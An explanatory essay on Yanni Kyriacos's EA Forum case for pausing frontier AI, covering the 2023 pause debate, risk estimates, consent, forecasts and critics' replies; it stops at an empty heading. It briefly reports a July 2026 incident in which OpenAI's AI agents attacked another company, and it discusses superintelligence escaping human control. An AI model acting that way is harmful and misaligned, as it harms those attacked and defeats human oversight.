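# Yanni Kyriacos's arguments on the EA Forum for pausing frontier AI

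## Who is Yanni Kyriacos, and what was the pause debate?

Yanni Kyriacos is a community organiser in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and a co-founder of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand. Since 2023 Kyriacos has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large companies build. Under a pause, companies would stop building more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally permanent catastrophe, but they agree much less about whether to campaign for a pause.

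Kyriacos argued for a pause mostly in passing, in remarks of a few sentences. *yanni kyriacos's Shortform* is a running collection of such remarks. "All of my takes are Hot", Kyriacos wrote there, adding that time constraints would otherwise prevent posting at all. This suggests giving any single remark limited weight.

### From advertising to AI safety

Kyriacos came to AI safety from marketing, and sat on an advisory board of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income. The charity's biography of Kyriacos lists 14 years in the corporate world, across tech startups, media companies, consultancies, and PR and advertising agencies. When it was written, Kyriacos was head of marketing at Spark Wave, a startup studio, and helped to lead AI Safety Australia and New Zealand on the side. Some of Kyriacos's arguments draw on marketing. One quick take criticises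 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in effective altruism, for recommending particular jobs at AI companies. It compares television adverts for cars, which are too bland to do much damage, with personalised emails, which annoy people when the personalisation is wrong.

The fullest account of the organising work is a 2025 funding appeal on the website Manifund, in which Kyriacos describes running the group with Chris Leong from 2022 to April 2024 (another passage gives 2021 as the start), usually for less than ten hours a week between them. They tried more than 15 kinds of event, taught introductory courses, opened chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and ran two grassroots advocacy campaigns with Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian policy group. Leong then left, and in May 2024 Kyriacos became full-time director on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds projects meant to protect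 humanity's long-run prospects.

The grant was for 52 weeks of "movement building". Kyriacos planned to spend about four and a half weeks on research and strategy, a week and a half on planning, and 46 weeks carrying out the plan. By late March 2025, the newsletter had grown from 118 subscribers to 454, more than 350 people had come to meetups in six cities, and a first careers conference had sold out with at least 55 attending. The group had also opened a shared office in Sydney. These figures are the applicant's own, from a request for $121,070 so that the group would not have to fall back on volunteers. In 2026, the group co-hosted a careers event in Australia where volunteers from PauseAI, the campaign described below, presented their position.

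Kyriacos's other project is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, a part-time course for people who want to do technical AI safety research. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos asked for $14,901.25 to run it for the first time in 2025, using teaching material from an existing programme called ARENA. Most comparable training is full-time and overseas. The organisers' report on the first course, *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*, explains that this shuts out skilled engineers who cannot pause their careers or leave their families for months. TARA students meet on Saturdays for 14 weeks. The first course took 21 people. The organisers accepted about 75 people across six cities in Asia and the Pacific for the round that began in March 2026. By then, Kyriacos was TARA's director.

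Little of this was campaigning for a pause. The grant paid for building a community. Kyriacos wrote that it did not cover emailing politicians, but Kyriacos emailed them anyway and urged others to do the same. The pause posts were a sideline to the job, and Kyriacos was open about this advocacy. For a time, Kyriacos's profile on LessWrong, a related discussion site about reasoning and AI, listed "Pause Advocate" directly under the two job titles.

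### How the EA Forum works

Most of what Kyriacos has written about a pause is on a quick takes page that Kyriacos opened on the EA Forum on 13 June 2023. Anyone with an account can publish full posts and questions, and can use quick takes, formerly called shortform, for less substantial thoughts. Each user has one quick takes page, where only that user can start threads but others can reply. An earlier account, named "yanni", has a smaller quick takes page.

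Readers vote on a comment or a quick take in two ways. They use karma votes, up or down, to judge whether it is worth other people's attention, and votes from users with more karma count for more. They use agreement votes to show whether they think the claim is true. A reader's two votes can easily differ. When Greg Colbourn, another supporter of a pause, posted a strongly worded appeal in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, one reader strongly upvoted it because they thought extra pause advocacy was probably the most neglected kind of safety work, but marked disagreement because Colbourn had called it the only way to survive.

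Kyriacos was relaxed about disagreement. In one quick take, Kyriacos wrote that someone whose posts all win upvotes and agreement is "playing it too safe", and a reader replied with some pleasure that the take itself had six agree votes and six disagree votes. Kyriacos also used agreement votes to poll readers on whether building more capable models at a leading AI company makes someone a bad person. Neither vote count works well as a survey, because karma is weighted and only people who happen to open the page vote.

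Forum readers knew Kyriacos as someone with opinions on many subjects, including the pause. In a listing from the end of 2024, Kyriacos had twenty top-level entries, and the only one with "pause" in its title had 18 points. The highest-scoring post, with 74 points, was about the leadership of effective altruism, and two others were about spiritual enlightenment.

### The pause debate of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI lab "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said the pause should be public and verifiable. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent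 review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to create them grew. The letter's signatories replied that this point had come.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By September there were about 30,000, but the labs did not stop. The signatories had wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Fortune also noted that nobody had explained how the verification would work, a gap that has troubled pause proposals ever since.

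The letter did make a halt something people could organise around. Within weeks Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, announced a public awareness campaign on LessWrong. "So far, it's just me and my wife", Samoylov wrote in *Campaign for AI Safety*, and asked for help from people in advertising, law, politics and the press. Samoylov had started taking AI risk seriously only a couple of weeks before, but in the comments wanted far more than a six-month pause, with work on new capabilities shut down indefinitely by law. Several readers urged caution. One raised the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people could each take a risky step alone, the one who most overrates it is the one who acts. Samoylov thanked three people for their warnings, including Chris Leong, Kyriacos's partner in running the Australian group.

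PauseAI started at about the same time, in Utrecht in May 2023 according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*, a machine-written page and so a weak source. Its volunteers first adopted the open letter's demand for a six-month pause, and later asked for an international pause lasting until developers can show that more capable AI is safe. At an early protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, they had a placard that read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all," as quoted in the campaign newsletter *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*. The protests got the attention, but PauseAI's founder later told Kyriacos, in a reply to a quick take, that they were a small part of the work and that most of the results had come from volunteers quietly lobbying politicians.

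Kyriacos entered the debate through Samoylov's campaign. In the first half of 2023, Kyriacos copied one of its newsletters to the EA Forum and LessWrong, noting that Samoylov had written it and that "as an advocate for the organisation I fully endorse it". At the time, the campaign had $2,073.24 in the bank, and a chat group called AGI Moratorium HQ had just over 160 members (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks). A test radio advert was running in Cairns, and Samoylov had already concluded that it needed to mention AI more than once, for listeners who tuned in halfway through. Samoylov spent that month mainly testing messages in surveys, to write a handbook on how to explain existential risk from AI and call for a moratorium. A later round of testing found that "godlike AI" was a decent working term, while "killer AI" worried people more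 but got less agreement.

Most of the argument was about a claim Kyriacos added to the newsletter, that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over. It is happening." Kyriacos wrote that readers only had to decide how they wanted to be involved. A Forum user called the statement "very hostile" and thought there was a decent chance that amateurs would damage later efforts, but liked Samoylov's message testing. Another user agreed with Kyriacos and thought the world had only "a few months" to put a pause in place if it wanted a 90% chance of survival. On LessWrong, a commenter objected to the logic, pointing out that people who have started something can stop, and that even if they won't, it still matters whether others should join them or give money.

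The LessWrong objection seems right, because the fact that outreach had begun didn't show whether it was wise. Kyriacos's practical point was stronger. Campaigns were going ahead whatever people on the Forum decided, so people with relevant skills could at least make them better.

In August, Kyriacos asked on the EA Forum why effective altruists weren't pushing for a pause. From 16 September, the Forum ran a debate on the subject, with invited writers taking different sides. At some point in these discussions, Kyriacos suggested in *yanni's Quick takes* that whether to push for a pause "Might Be The Wrong Question", since much of the public would soon be demanding one anyway.

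### Three proposals under one name

People in these arguments used "pause" for at least three different things, and an objection to one of them often misses the others.

The open letter called for a temporary pause. In a temporary pause, work stops at a stated level of capability and resumes after a set period or once a condition is met, such as a demonstration that the next model is safe. A fixed period is the easiest version to describe and perhaps to agree on. Its critics object that chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, so companies might then advance quickly and make up much of the lost time.

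Holly Elmore, who took up pause campaigning after the letter, said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that by "pause" she meant "an indefinite global pause" on AI more advanced than what already existed. An indefinite pause would require far more of governments. The leading powers would have to agree to it, then enforce it on companies and each other, while better hardware and methods made it steadily easier to break. Some people who would welcome the first version oppose this one. One Forum user thought that a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, but that a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe. In their view, it would mean either the end of all scientific progress or constant surveillance of everyone with a computer.

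Another option is a general slowdown, in which nobody has to stop. Safety rules, legal liability for harm, limits on computing power or high costs delay each new model. A single country can begin without waiting for a treaty, and each measure gains some time even if the others fail. But this may slow the wrong people. Campaigns for a full stop raise a similar worry. The Forum post *We're Not Ready* warns that calling for a pause now could produce only a "partial pause", with some countries bound by regulation and others not.

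Kyriacos did not distinguish between these. The August question, *Am I taking crazy pills?* (Kyriacos, 2023), first describes a pause lasting until AI "can be proven" to carry less than roughly a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, then a few lines later calls it "an indefinite pause". The two are much the same if nobody expects such a proof for a very long time, but Kyriacos didn't say that. A line on Kyriacos's Forum profile, still on the LessWrong one in 2026, calls for a global moratorium until a worldwide referendum or consensus approves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. That condition is political consent, and the line mentions no safety threshold.

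### The posts, by date

- **First half of 2023:** the Campaign for AI Safety newsletter, with Kyriacos's endorsement.
- **13 June 2023:** Kyriacos opens the main quick takes page.
- **15 August 2023:** *Am I taking crazy pills?*, in which Kyriacos asks why effective altruists are not campaigning for a pause. Replies arrived from the next day until 5 September.
- **By late July 2024:** quick takes asking for five times as much pause advocacy, calling for a referendum and a moratorium, predicting that virtually every reader would become a pause advocate by 2029, and reporting meetings with Australian politicians.
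- **17 October 2024:** *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*.
- **September 2026:** a quick take with a script, which Kyriacos had the AI model Claude write, for telling relatives about a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, and about the AI company employees who had since called for a slowdown.

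## Why did Kyriacos think frontier AI should be halted?

Kyriacos gave three reasons for a halt in different posts, without connecting them: AI might kill everyone, nobody has asked the world's people whether they want superintelligence, and AI is improving faster than people can adjust to it. Each reason supports halting something slightly different and ending the pause on a different condition.

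### The risk of catastrophe

Kyriacos didn't explain the 0.1% limit on existential risk in the August 2023 question, or say whether it applied to each new model or to AI as a whole. A limit for each model would be much looser, since twenty models that each carried a 0.1% risk would together carry a risk of about 2%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had written about ways to slow AI down, asked in reply who would do the pausing and what the rules would be.

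Kyriacos also wanted the low risk "proven", which is harder. Engineers can show that a component rarely fails by running it many times. If it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. Nobody can test for extinction like this, because the first failure would kill everyone, and good behaviour from a weaker model in a laboratory may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave when millions of people use it. A developer would have to argue for safety indirectly, by showing that the model can't do catastrophic harm, or wouldn't try to, or that people would catch it in time. If there is a 2% chance that this argument contains a serious mistake, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, the risk is already 0.2%, twice the limit. It is hard to see how anyone could meet this standard for a system more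 capable than people, so in practice the condition amounts to the indefinite pause that Kyriacos also asked for.

Kyriacos also doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence. In a quick take, Kyriacos was "extremely confused" by people who worried that someone would misuse one, since this assumes that people could control it. Kyriacos's intuition was that people couldn't control a model beyond some level of power, unless it could be 100 times more powerful than GPT-4 and still have no agency. I doubt that exception, because companies have since built agents on purpose.

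A powerful system might also have goals of its own and still do what people ask. Alignment researchers are trying to achieve this, and the intuition gives no reason to think they must fail. Kyriacos made the point better in a template email to Australian politicians, with an argument that works whether or not control is possible. Kyriacos wrote that nobody knows how to align AI with complex human values, so a superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal and people might be unable to stop it. The email added that if it did stay under control, whoever held it could use it to manipulate masses of people or topple governments.

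In the email, Kyriacos also wrote that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superintelligence will end humanity, and that AI safety scientists put the chance at 30% on average. The first figure seems to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 48% of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Their median answer was 5%, and the question was about human-level machines, not superintelligence. The 30% matches the average in a small 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because people did too little technical safety research. That includes some futures where humanity survives. People who take jobs in AI safety also tend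 to be worried about AI already.

So Kyriacos stated both figures too strongly, though this matters less than it might because even a 5% risk is fifty times Kyriacos's limit. The argument's weak point is that it relies on guesses about an unprecedented event, which may not be good enough to base policy on.

A commenter caught a plainer mistake in Kyriacos's claim to politicians that in 2020 forecasters expected AI to pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 did so in March 2023. The linked question, on the forecasting site Metaculus, had much stricter criteria. A single system had to pass a demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT after training on fewer than ten SAT exams, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Kyriacos compared a forecast about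 all four with a result on something like one of them, which makes the forecasters look more wrong than they were.

Kyriacos sometimes doubted that extinction was the worst outcome. After about two years in AI safety, Kyriacos admitted feeling that the painless overnight death of every living thing would be less bad than hundreds of millions of people living in poverty, or hundreds of billions of animals being tortured. One reader replied that most people living in poverty would rather not die tonight. The Forum user titotal doubted that AI would kill everyone, and thought the deaths would not be painless if it did. In another quick take, Kyriacos asked how bad factory farming would have to get before people wanted to speed AI up. Kyriacos raised these points as puzzles, but anyone who accepted them would have much less reason to want a pause.

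### The missing referendum

One of Kyriacos's arguments rests on consent and doesn't depend on the odds of disaster. In a profile line, Kyriacos calls it "ethically unjustifiable" to create superintelligent agents without a worldwide referendum. Replying to an announcement that a developer was now aiming for superintelligence, Kyriacos expressed astonishment at the arrogance of making that decision on behalf of "literally everyone".

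Even if the risk of extinction were one in a million, superintelligence would still change who holds power and what people do all day, probably permanently. People can reasonably object to someone else making that choice for them, just as a patient can object to surgery done without consent, even if it succeeds. The argument could therefore support a halt at a risk far below 0.1%, but it could also end a halt too early. If the world voted yes in a referendum while the risk was 10%, the result would permit what Kyriacos's safety threshold forbids, and Kyriacos never wrote which should take priority.

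It is also unclear how much agreement would count as consent. A referendum normally needs only a majority, while a consensus needs nearly everyone. In another quick take, Kyriacos objected that developers were pursuing their goal without the consent of "all governments", a standard that would give every state a veto. No existing body could hold a world vote, and many governments don't hold free votes at home. The template email cites a poll in which 63% of Americans supported regulation to prevent superintelligence, but the poll covered only one country and wasn't a vote. Kyriacos complained in another thread that some surveys measure attitudes people express when prompted, which may not be the ones already on their minds. A referendum on superintelligence would have the same problem, since most voters would be thinking about it for the first time.

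The best reason to stop until the vote is that waiting leaves both options open, while a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. But people who die of a disease that AI might have cured haven't consented to waiting either. The argument seems right for a delay of a few years, and less so for one of many decades, when a great many people would have died without seeing any benefit.

The argument also covers less than Kyriacos wanted, because it applies to superintelligent agents and the next frontier model may not be one. To justify stopping that model too, Kyriacos would need to add that nobody can tell in advance which model will be superintelligent. The profile line makes this less clear because it states that "we already have AGI", while the email warns politicians that the world is still moving towards it.

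### The speed of change

Kyriacos thought that AI was advancing quickly and that most people would notice late, because "we can't feel when we're on an exponential". Kyriacos suggested that readers write down a personal red line, an AI ability that would make them extremely worried or persuade them to support a pause. This is a good idea whatever one thinks of pausing, since a new ability is harder to explain away if one has already named it. Kyriacos also wanted more than 40% of AI safety resources to go into making national governments take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid AI progress) within three years.

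Many of these worries came with numbers. Few of the quick takes carry dates, so most of the dates here are estimates.

| Written | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | "Short timelines" of about 10 years, presumably to AGI | About 2033 | Open |
| By about the end of 2024 | 25% chance of cheap, capable agents in 2 to 3 years | By 2027 | Happened |
| By about the end of 2024 | "Good chance" of 15% unemployment in under two years | By the end of 2026 | No sign of it |
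| About autumn 2024 | Unemployment could rise from 5% to 15% in three years | Autumn 2027 | Open |
| By about the end of 2024 | Travel agents lose 50%, or over 80%, of their jobs in three years | 2027 | Open |
| By about the end of 2024 | Surge of public concern, as capable agents arrive | Around 2026 | Partly right |

The unemployment forecasts drew the most resistance. The Forum user huw called the rise to 15% "an extraordinary claim", noting that US unemployment had gone up by only 0.7 percentage points in the nearly two years since ChatGPT came out, and asked what would cause the jump. Kyriacos replied that companies had been slow to adopt language models and that everything would change once basic agents were available, and described the ten-point rise as "a guess at how much work is basic admin". Another user, Larks, compared the forecast rise with the financial crisis, when unemployment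 went from 5% to 10% in about two years. Kyriacos's forecast works out to a faster but comparable rise, at 3.3 points a year against 2.5.

Travel agents were Kyriacos's favourite example. One reader replied that the industry had survived booking websites, presumably because some customers like dealing with a person. Similarly, huw knew people who avoided self-checkouts for that reason. Kyriacos expected lifelike avatars to make booking a trip feel like a video call with a colleague. Another reader offered to bet, at four-to-one odds, that travel agents' share of American employment in the 2027 figures would still be above a fifth of its 2023 level.

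Kyriacos's forecast was most accurate about the technology. Kyriacos imagined an agent as powerful as GPT-4 that would cost less than $100 a month and could buy a television and arrange for someone to mount it on the wall. OpenAI began selling agents in mid-2025. Kyriacos had given this only a one-in-four chance, so the forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

The job losses Kyriacos predicted have not happened so far. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* describes agents as something that "may one day result in significant job loss", which suggests that unemployment has not reached 15%. The economist, Kathryn Anne Edwards, doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, though Edwards wants the government to repair the safety net. In the same series, James Manyika of Google explained why it is much easier to automate a task than a job. That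 is a problem for Kyriacos's estimate, which inferred the share of people who would lose their jobs directly from the share of work that is routine. The three-year forecasts run until 2027, but agents have been on sale for more than a year, and Kyriacos had expected their arrival to make a major difference.

Kyriacos's forecast about public concern is harder to judge. Kyriacos expected a surge around 2026 at least as large as the one after ChatGPT, perhaps followed by another apparent plateau. titotal replied that concern follows real effects on ordinary people, and that little had changed for them since 2022. By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for a slowdown, which fits the forecast, but they don't represent the general public. In September, Kyriacos still thought relatives needed someone to explain the July incident to them. Kyriacos had also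 been "pretty confident" that most people would soon have very negative attitudes to the big AI labs. titotal thought public attitudes were already close to that, since 45% of Americans had a negative view of technology companies in 2021.

In one quick take, Kyriacos asked readers for cases in which a group like the AI safety community had been badly wrong about a new technology. Someone offered nanotechnology, which alarmed many people in the 1990s but then, unlike AI, made almost no progress. Kyriacos replied, "I hope you're right".

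Even so, speed is the weakest of the three reasons for halting development. Stein-Perlman expected human-level AI about as soon as Kyriacos did, giving it a 50% chance within nine years, but still had doubts about a pause. Halting new models also wouldn't save many jobs if existing ones could replace people. Kyriacos recognized this and argued that current AI could transform society if companies deployed it a thousand times more widely, so a pause should cover its use as well. Unemployment benefits or a basic income, which the template email mentions, would deal with lost jobs more directly.

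### Confused or callous?

Kyriacos admitted to being attached to the judgement that anyone working on capabilities at a big lab is "either extremely confused or callous", and asked what nuance was missing.

The Forum user Linch replied that some of them think catastrophe is unlikely and don't give great weight to future generations, so working on a dangerous technology could be justified if its benefits were large enough. Kyriacos would accept this if they put the risk below about 0.01%, but found it hard to believe they did. Linch answered that some people see AGI as the best path to curing cancer, and that if you care mainly about people alive today, a cure one year sooner is "probably worth quite a bit of x-risk".

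A rough calculation supports Linch. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and about 8 billion people are alive. Someone who counts only those lives would break even at a risk of about 0.12%, which is twelve times Kyriacos's limit in this exchange and close to the 0.1% of August 2023. The calculation is biased in the labs' favor, because it assumes that the cure saves everyone and ignores how many years each person has left. But it shows that a person could reject the 0.01% limit without being confused or callous. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could not use this calculation to justify taking it.

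Linch thought that the labs' staff don't behave like people doing such important work. In Linch's view, they neglect information security and worry about rivals more than someone who only wanted cancer cured would. Kyriacos later explained that "confused" was meant in a Buddhist sense, that these people had not taken in how much suffering they would cause themselves and others.

Another user, Dicentra, agreed that most people in these jobs are confused, callous or something similar, and thought that contributing to frontier capabilities was extremely destructive on average. But Dicentra hoped that many safety-minded people would stay, because if the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will care less about safety. Dicentra added that a few insiders can improve a lab's culture, report wrongdoing, gain experience that leads to a government post, or earn a lot of money to give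 away.

Kyriacos doubted nearly all of this, arguing that people who join for the experience tend to find reasons to stay, and that they will have wasted their time if AGI is close. Kyriacos also argued that a junior employee had little chance of changing OpenAI, since board members had tried and lost their seats. Kyriacos had been a whistleblower at News Corp, found it extremely difficult, and expected few others to manage it. Dicentra replied that several OpenAI employees had already blown the whistle, that full-time colleagues influence a workplace more than part-time directors do, and that early staff held shares worth millions. Dicentra conceded that the experience was probably not worth it if AGI was less than two years away.

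Dicentra's argument is stronger on whistleblowing, where there were real cases to cite. Kyriacos's worry that people will talk themselves into staying is harder to answer, and Dicentra largely accepted it, advising most safety-minded people against capabilities work. Both also wanted labs to pause, but they disagreed about what a worried person should do while the labs carry on.

Kyriacos warned people with short timelines that working at a lab could also damage their careers, because the public might come to hate the companies. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, thought a lab job was more likely to help, since AI expertise would be in demand if AI was automating much of the economy. Kyriacos also gave a 75% chance that steering effective altruists into lab jobs would become contentious within a year. When pressed, Kyriacos described this as at least ten Forum posts with more than 100 comments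 between them. A reader later checked and found only one post that probably qualified.

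## Why did Kyriacos want effective altruists to campaign for a pause, and what did they reply?

Kyriacos posted *Am I taking crazy pills?* in August 2023 because many effective altruists seemed willing to let companies keep building more capable AI despite the danger. Kyriacos called this "obviously a terrible thing" and asked for the best reasons not to push for a pause. Nobody in the thread defended carrying on, but those who replied doubted that campaigning would produce a pause, or at least one that did more good than harm.

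### The magic button

Larks replied that being willing to press a magic button that pauses AI everywhere is very different from thinking that campaigning is the best use of your time. Larks suspected that most effective altruists who worry about existential risk would press the button. But someone who would press it could still believe that their next hour or dollar would do more good in, say, technical research.

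Another user, Pato, asked why Kyriacos thought so many effective altruists were happy to continue. Kyriacos pointed to how little people discussed a pause on the Forum, on podcasts and on Twitter, to the "dismal success rate" of grant applications for this kind of work, and to "vibe". All of this fits Larks's explanation just as well, because people who would press the button but can't see how to build one would also say little about it and fund little. Kyriacos did have a point about the Forum. The best collection of writing on slowing AI that Ben West could recommend wasn't on the Forum, and Greg Colbourn suggested that someone copy it there.

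Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with Larks about the button and gave two reasons why its absence matters. The first is that a pause is hard to achieve, so effort spent on it may be wasted. The second is that a campaign that only partly succeeds may make things worse. If only the leading companies slow down, others catch up, and then more companies have to agree before anyone can slow down again. If only the careful companies slow down, the careless ones take the lead. If a pause ends too early, developers will have more computing power than they have used. For example, if the supply of chips doubled every year, a company could go straight from a three-year pause to a training run eight times larger, skipping the models in between, where problems might have shown up while they were still small.

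Kyriacos replied four days later that the leading companies were too far ahead for new rivals to be much of a worry, especially with AGI perhaps ten years away. Kyriacos added that a campaign with some success would show that the strategy worked and that others could scale it up. The objection sounded to Kyriacos like a demand for "an immediately perfect strategy".

Stein-Perlman replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over companies such as Meta and Inflection. Stein-Perlman favored early successes that would help build a lasting system, with global monitoring of computing power, tests for dangerous abilities during large training runs, and perhaps a cap on the size of those runs, but thought most victories for a pause campaign probably wouldn't lead to such a system.

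Stein-Perlman was right about the lead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Kyriacos's short timelines leave less time for rivals to catch up, but also less time for a campaign to grow. Kyriacos's point about scaling up is better, since political movements usually do grow out of partial wins. But the win has to leave something that people can extend, such as a law or an inspectorate, and a company that stops for a few months and then resumes leaves very little.

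### What a partial pause would buy

Kyriacos never answered Stein-Perlman's question about who would pause and under what rules, but others have since. The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict some research, because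 better methods can produce more capable models with the same computing power.

In their proposal, Scher and colleagues accept much of what Stein-Perlman said about partial pauses. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. Their proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of stored-up computing power either. The coalition would track new chips, but factories could go on making them, and if the agreement collapsed, all those chips would be available at once. One supporter of a pause has argued elsewhere that a pause that ends in a sudden jump is simply a failed pause. That's true, but campaigners can't guarantee that a pause will succeed. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't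 exist yet, so they have answered Stein-Perlman's question about rules but not the one about feasibility.

In November 2026 Anthropic took a much smaller step. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagreed. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Its forecasting model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic carried on with its research during the delay, so it will presumably start the training run with better methods than it had in November.

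The episode suggests that a small pause by one company does little, but it isn't much evidence that such a pause does harm. It seems to fit Stein-Perlman's fear, since a careful company gives up six weeks of a lead that may be only a few months long and the world gains only a few days. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it hardly helps Anthropic's rivals either. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the time, such as better security, which is worth having even if it doesn't delay dangerous AI at all.

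The delay is even weaker evidence about a global pause, which would stop both research and training everywhere at once. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming slowly only if the talks fail. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. If it kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the same model predicts a delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would add about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but slowing the research itself seems to gain far more time than postponing a single run.

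Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay either. A LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed the computers for the next stage anyway. Another thought someone inside would blow the whistle if so. A third explained why a company that wants a slowdown may still refuse to stop alone. If it believes things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, it will conclude that stopping makes everyone less safe. That follows from the numbers, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, even if its trust is misplaced.

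### The case for campaigning

In later quick takes, Kyriacos argued for campaigning on the grounds that the public wanted frontier AI regulated, but no grassroots organisation seemed to be turning that wish into pressure on politicians. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, estimated that 51% of the American public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov's polls, which used less neutral wording, found 58 to 61% support. Support expressed in response to a poll may not decide many votes. If anything, that is a reason to campaign, but it also means campaigners still have much of the work to do.

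By April 2024 Kyriacos was asking for five times as much pause advocacy, and added that after 12 months it would be fine to look again and perhaps say "ok that's enough Pause advocacy". This answers Larks better than anything in the August thread, because it addresses Larks's question about the value of a bit more campaigning, given what people were already doing. A small movement can grow fivefold without taking much away from research, so even someone who thought research mattered more could agree. But Kyriacos didn't say how much advocacy there was or what the extra should achieve in the 12 months, so it's hard to know what the review would cover.

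Kyriacos also disagreed a little with PauseAI about how to campaign. Kyriacos thought it concentrated on protests and the media, and suggested that a separate organisation should bring worried citizens to their politicians, as Results Australia does on global poverty. Kyriacos argued that separate groups could specialise and that politicians might see them differently, but was "pretty unsure". PauseAI's founder, who posts as joepio, had built a tool and run workshops to help its volunteers write to their representatives. Joepio replied that lobbying and protest belonged together, as at Greenpeace, because protests attract volunteers who then lobby, and because they help politicians recognise the group's name. This seems plausible for a small organisation that needs recruits. However, joepio didn't say what the lobbying had achieved, and a politician who dislikes protesters may be less willing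 to meet their colleagues.

In another question, Kyriacos asked readers to imagine that GPT-8 had arrived in 2026 and killed everyone, and to say what their biggest mistakes would have been. Kyriacos, who was then spending about 10% of working time on AI safety, suggested that the answer might be not committing to it completely, or not protesting more in public. One reader regretted not moving fast enough into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Another thought that no feasible amount of interpretability research would help if AI was that close to killing everyone, and preferred to limit the damage early systems could do, for instance by preparing ways to shut down big cloud computing services quickly. A third felt that everything except pushing for a global moratorium was "rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic".

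The exercise is useful for people who say that AI may kill them soon and then live as if it won't. But it can't settle which work to do. If you assume that everyone died, then everything people tried failed, which makes the things they didn't try look better than they should. If they had spent those years on protests, they could regret not doing more research.

### Was 2023 too early?

Some people who were open to a pause thought 2023 was too early for one. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that a pause would do much more good later, when the dangers were closer, and that a voluntary one now might use up the chance to pause then. Shulman preferred to spend political effort on alignment research and on helping governments supervise companies, but was more sympathetic to a binding agreement among the great powers. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models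 of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and compares slowing down then to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

Holly Elmore firmly rejected this. In an argument with the user Denkenberger on the Forum, she said that nobody can time a campaign so precisely, and that to get a pause at any point "you have to start asking now". She also disputed the idea that society gets only one chance, arguing that a pause becomes more popular as more people hear about it. Denkenberger suggested campaigning immediately for a pause that would begin only when AI crossed some threshold.

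Denkenberger's suggestion seems the best of these. Building public support and writing the rules takes years, as Elmore says, and Shulman worries about when to use them. Amodei's argument also applies only to alignment research. Weak models may have been poor subjects for that research, but governments could have used the time to set up the monitoring that Stein-Perlman wanted. Amodei also ran one of the companies that a pause in 2023 would have stopped.

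### Did effective altruists just find protest embarrassing?

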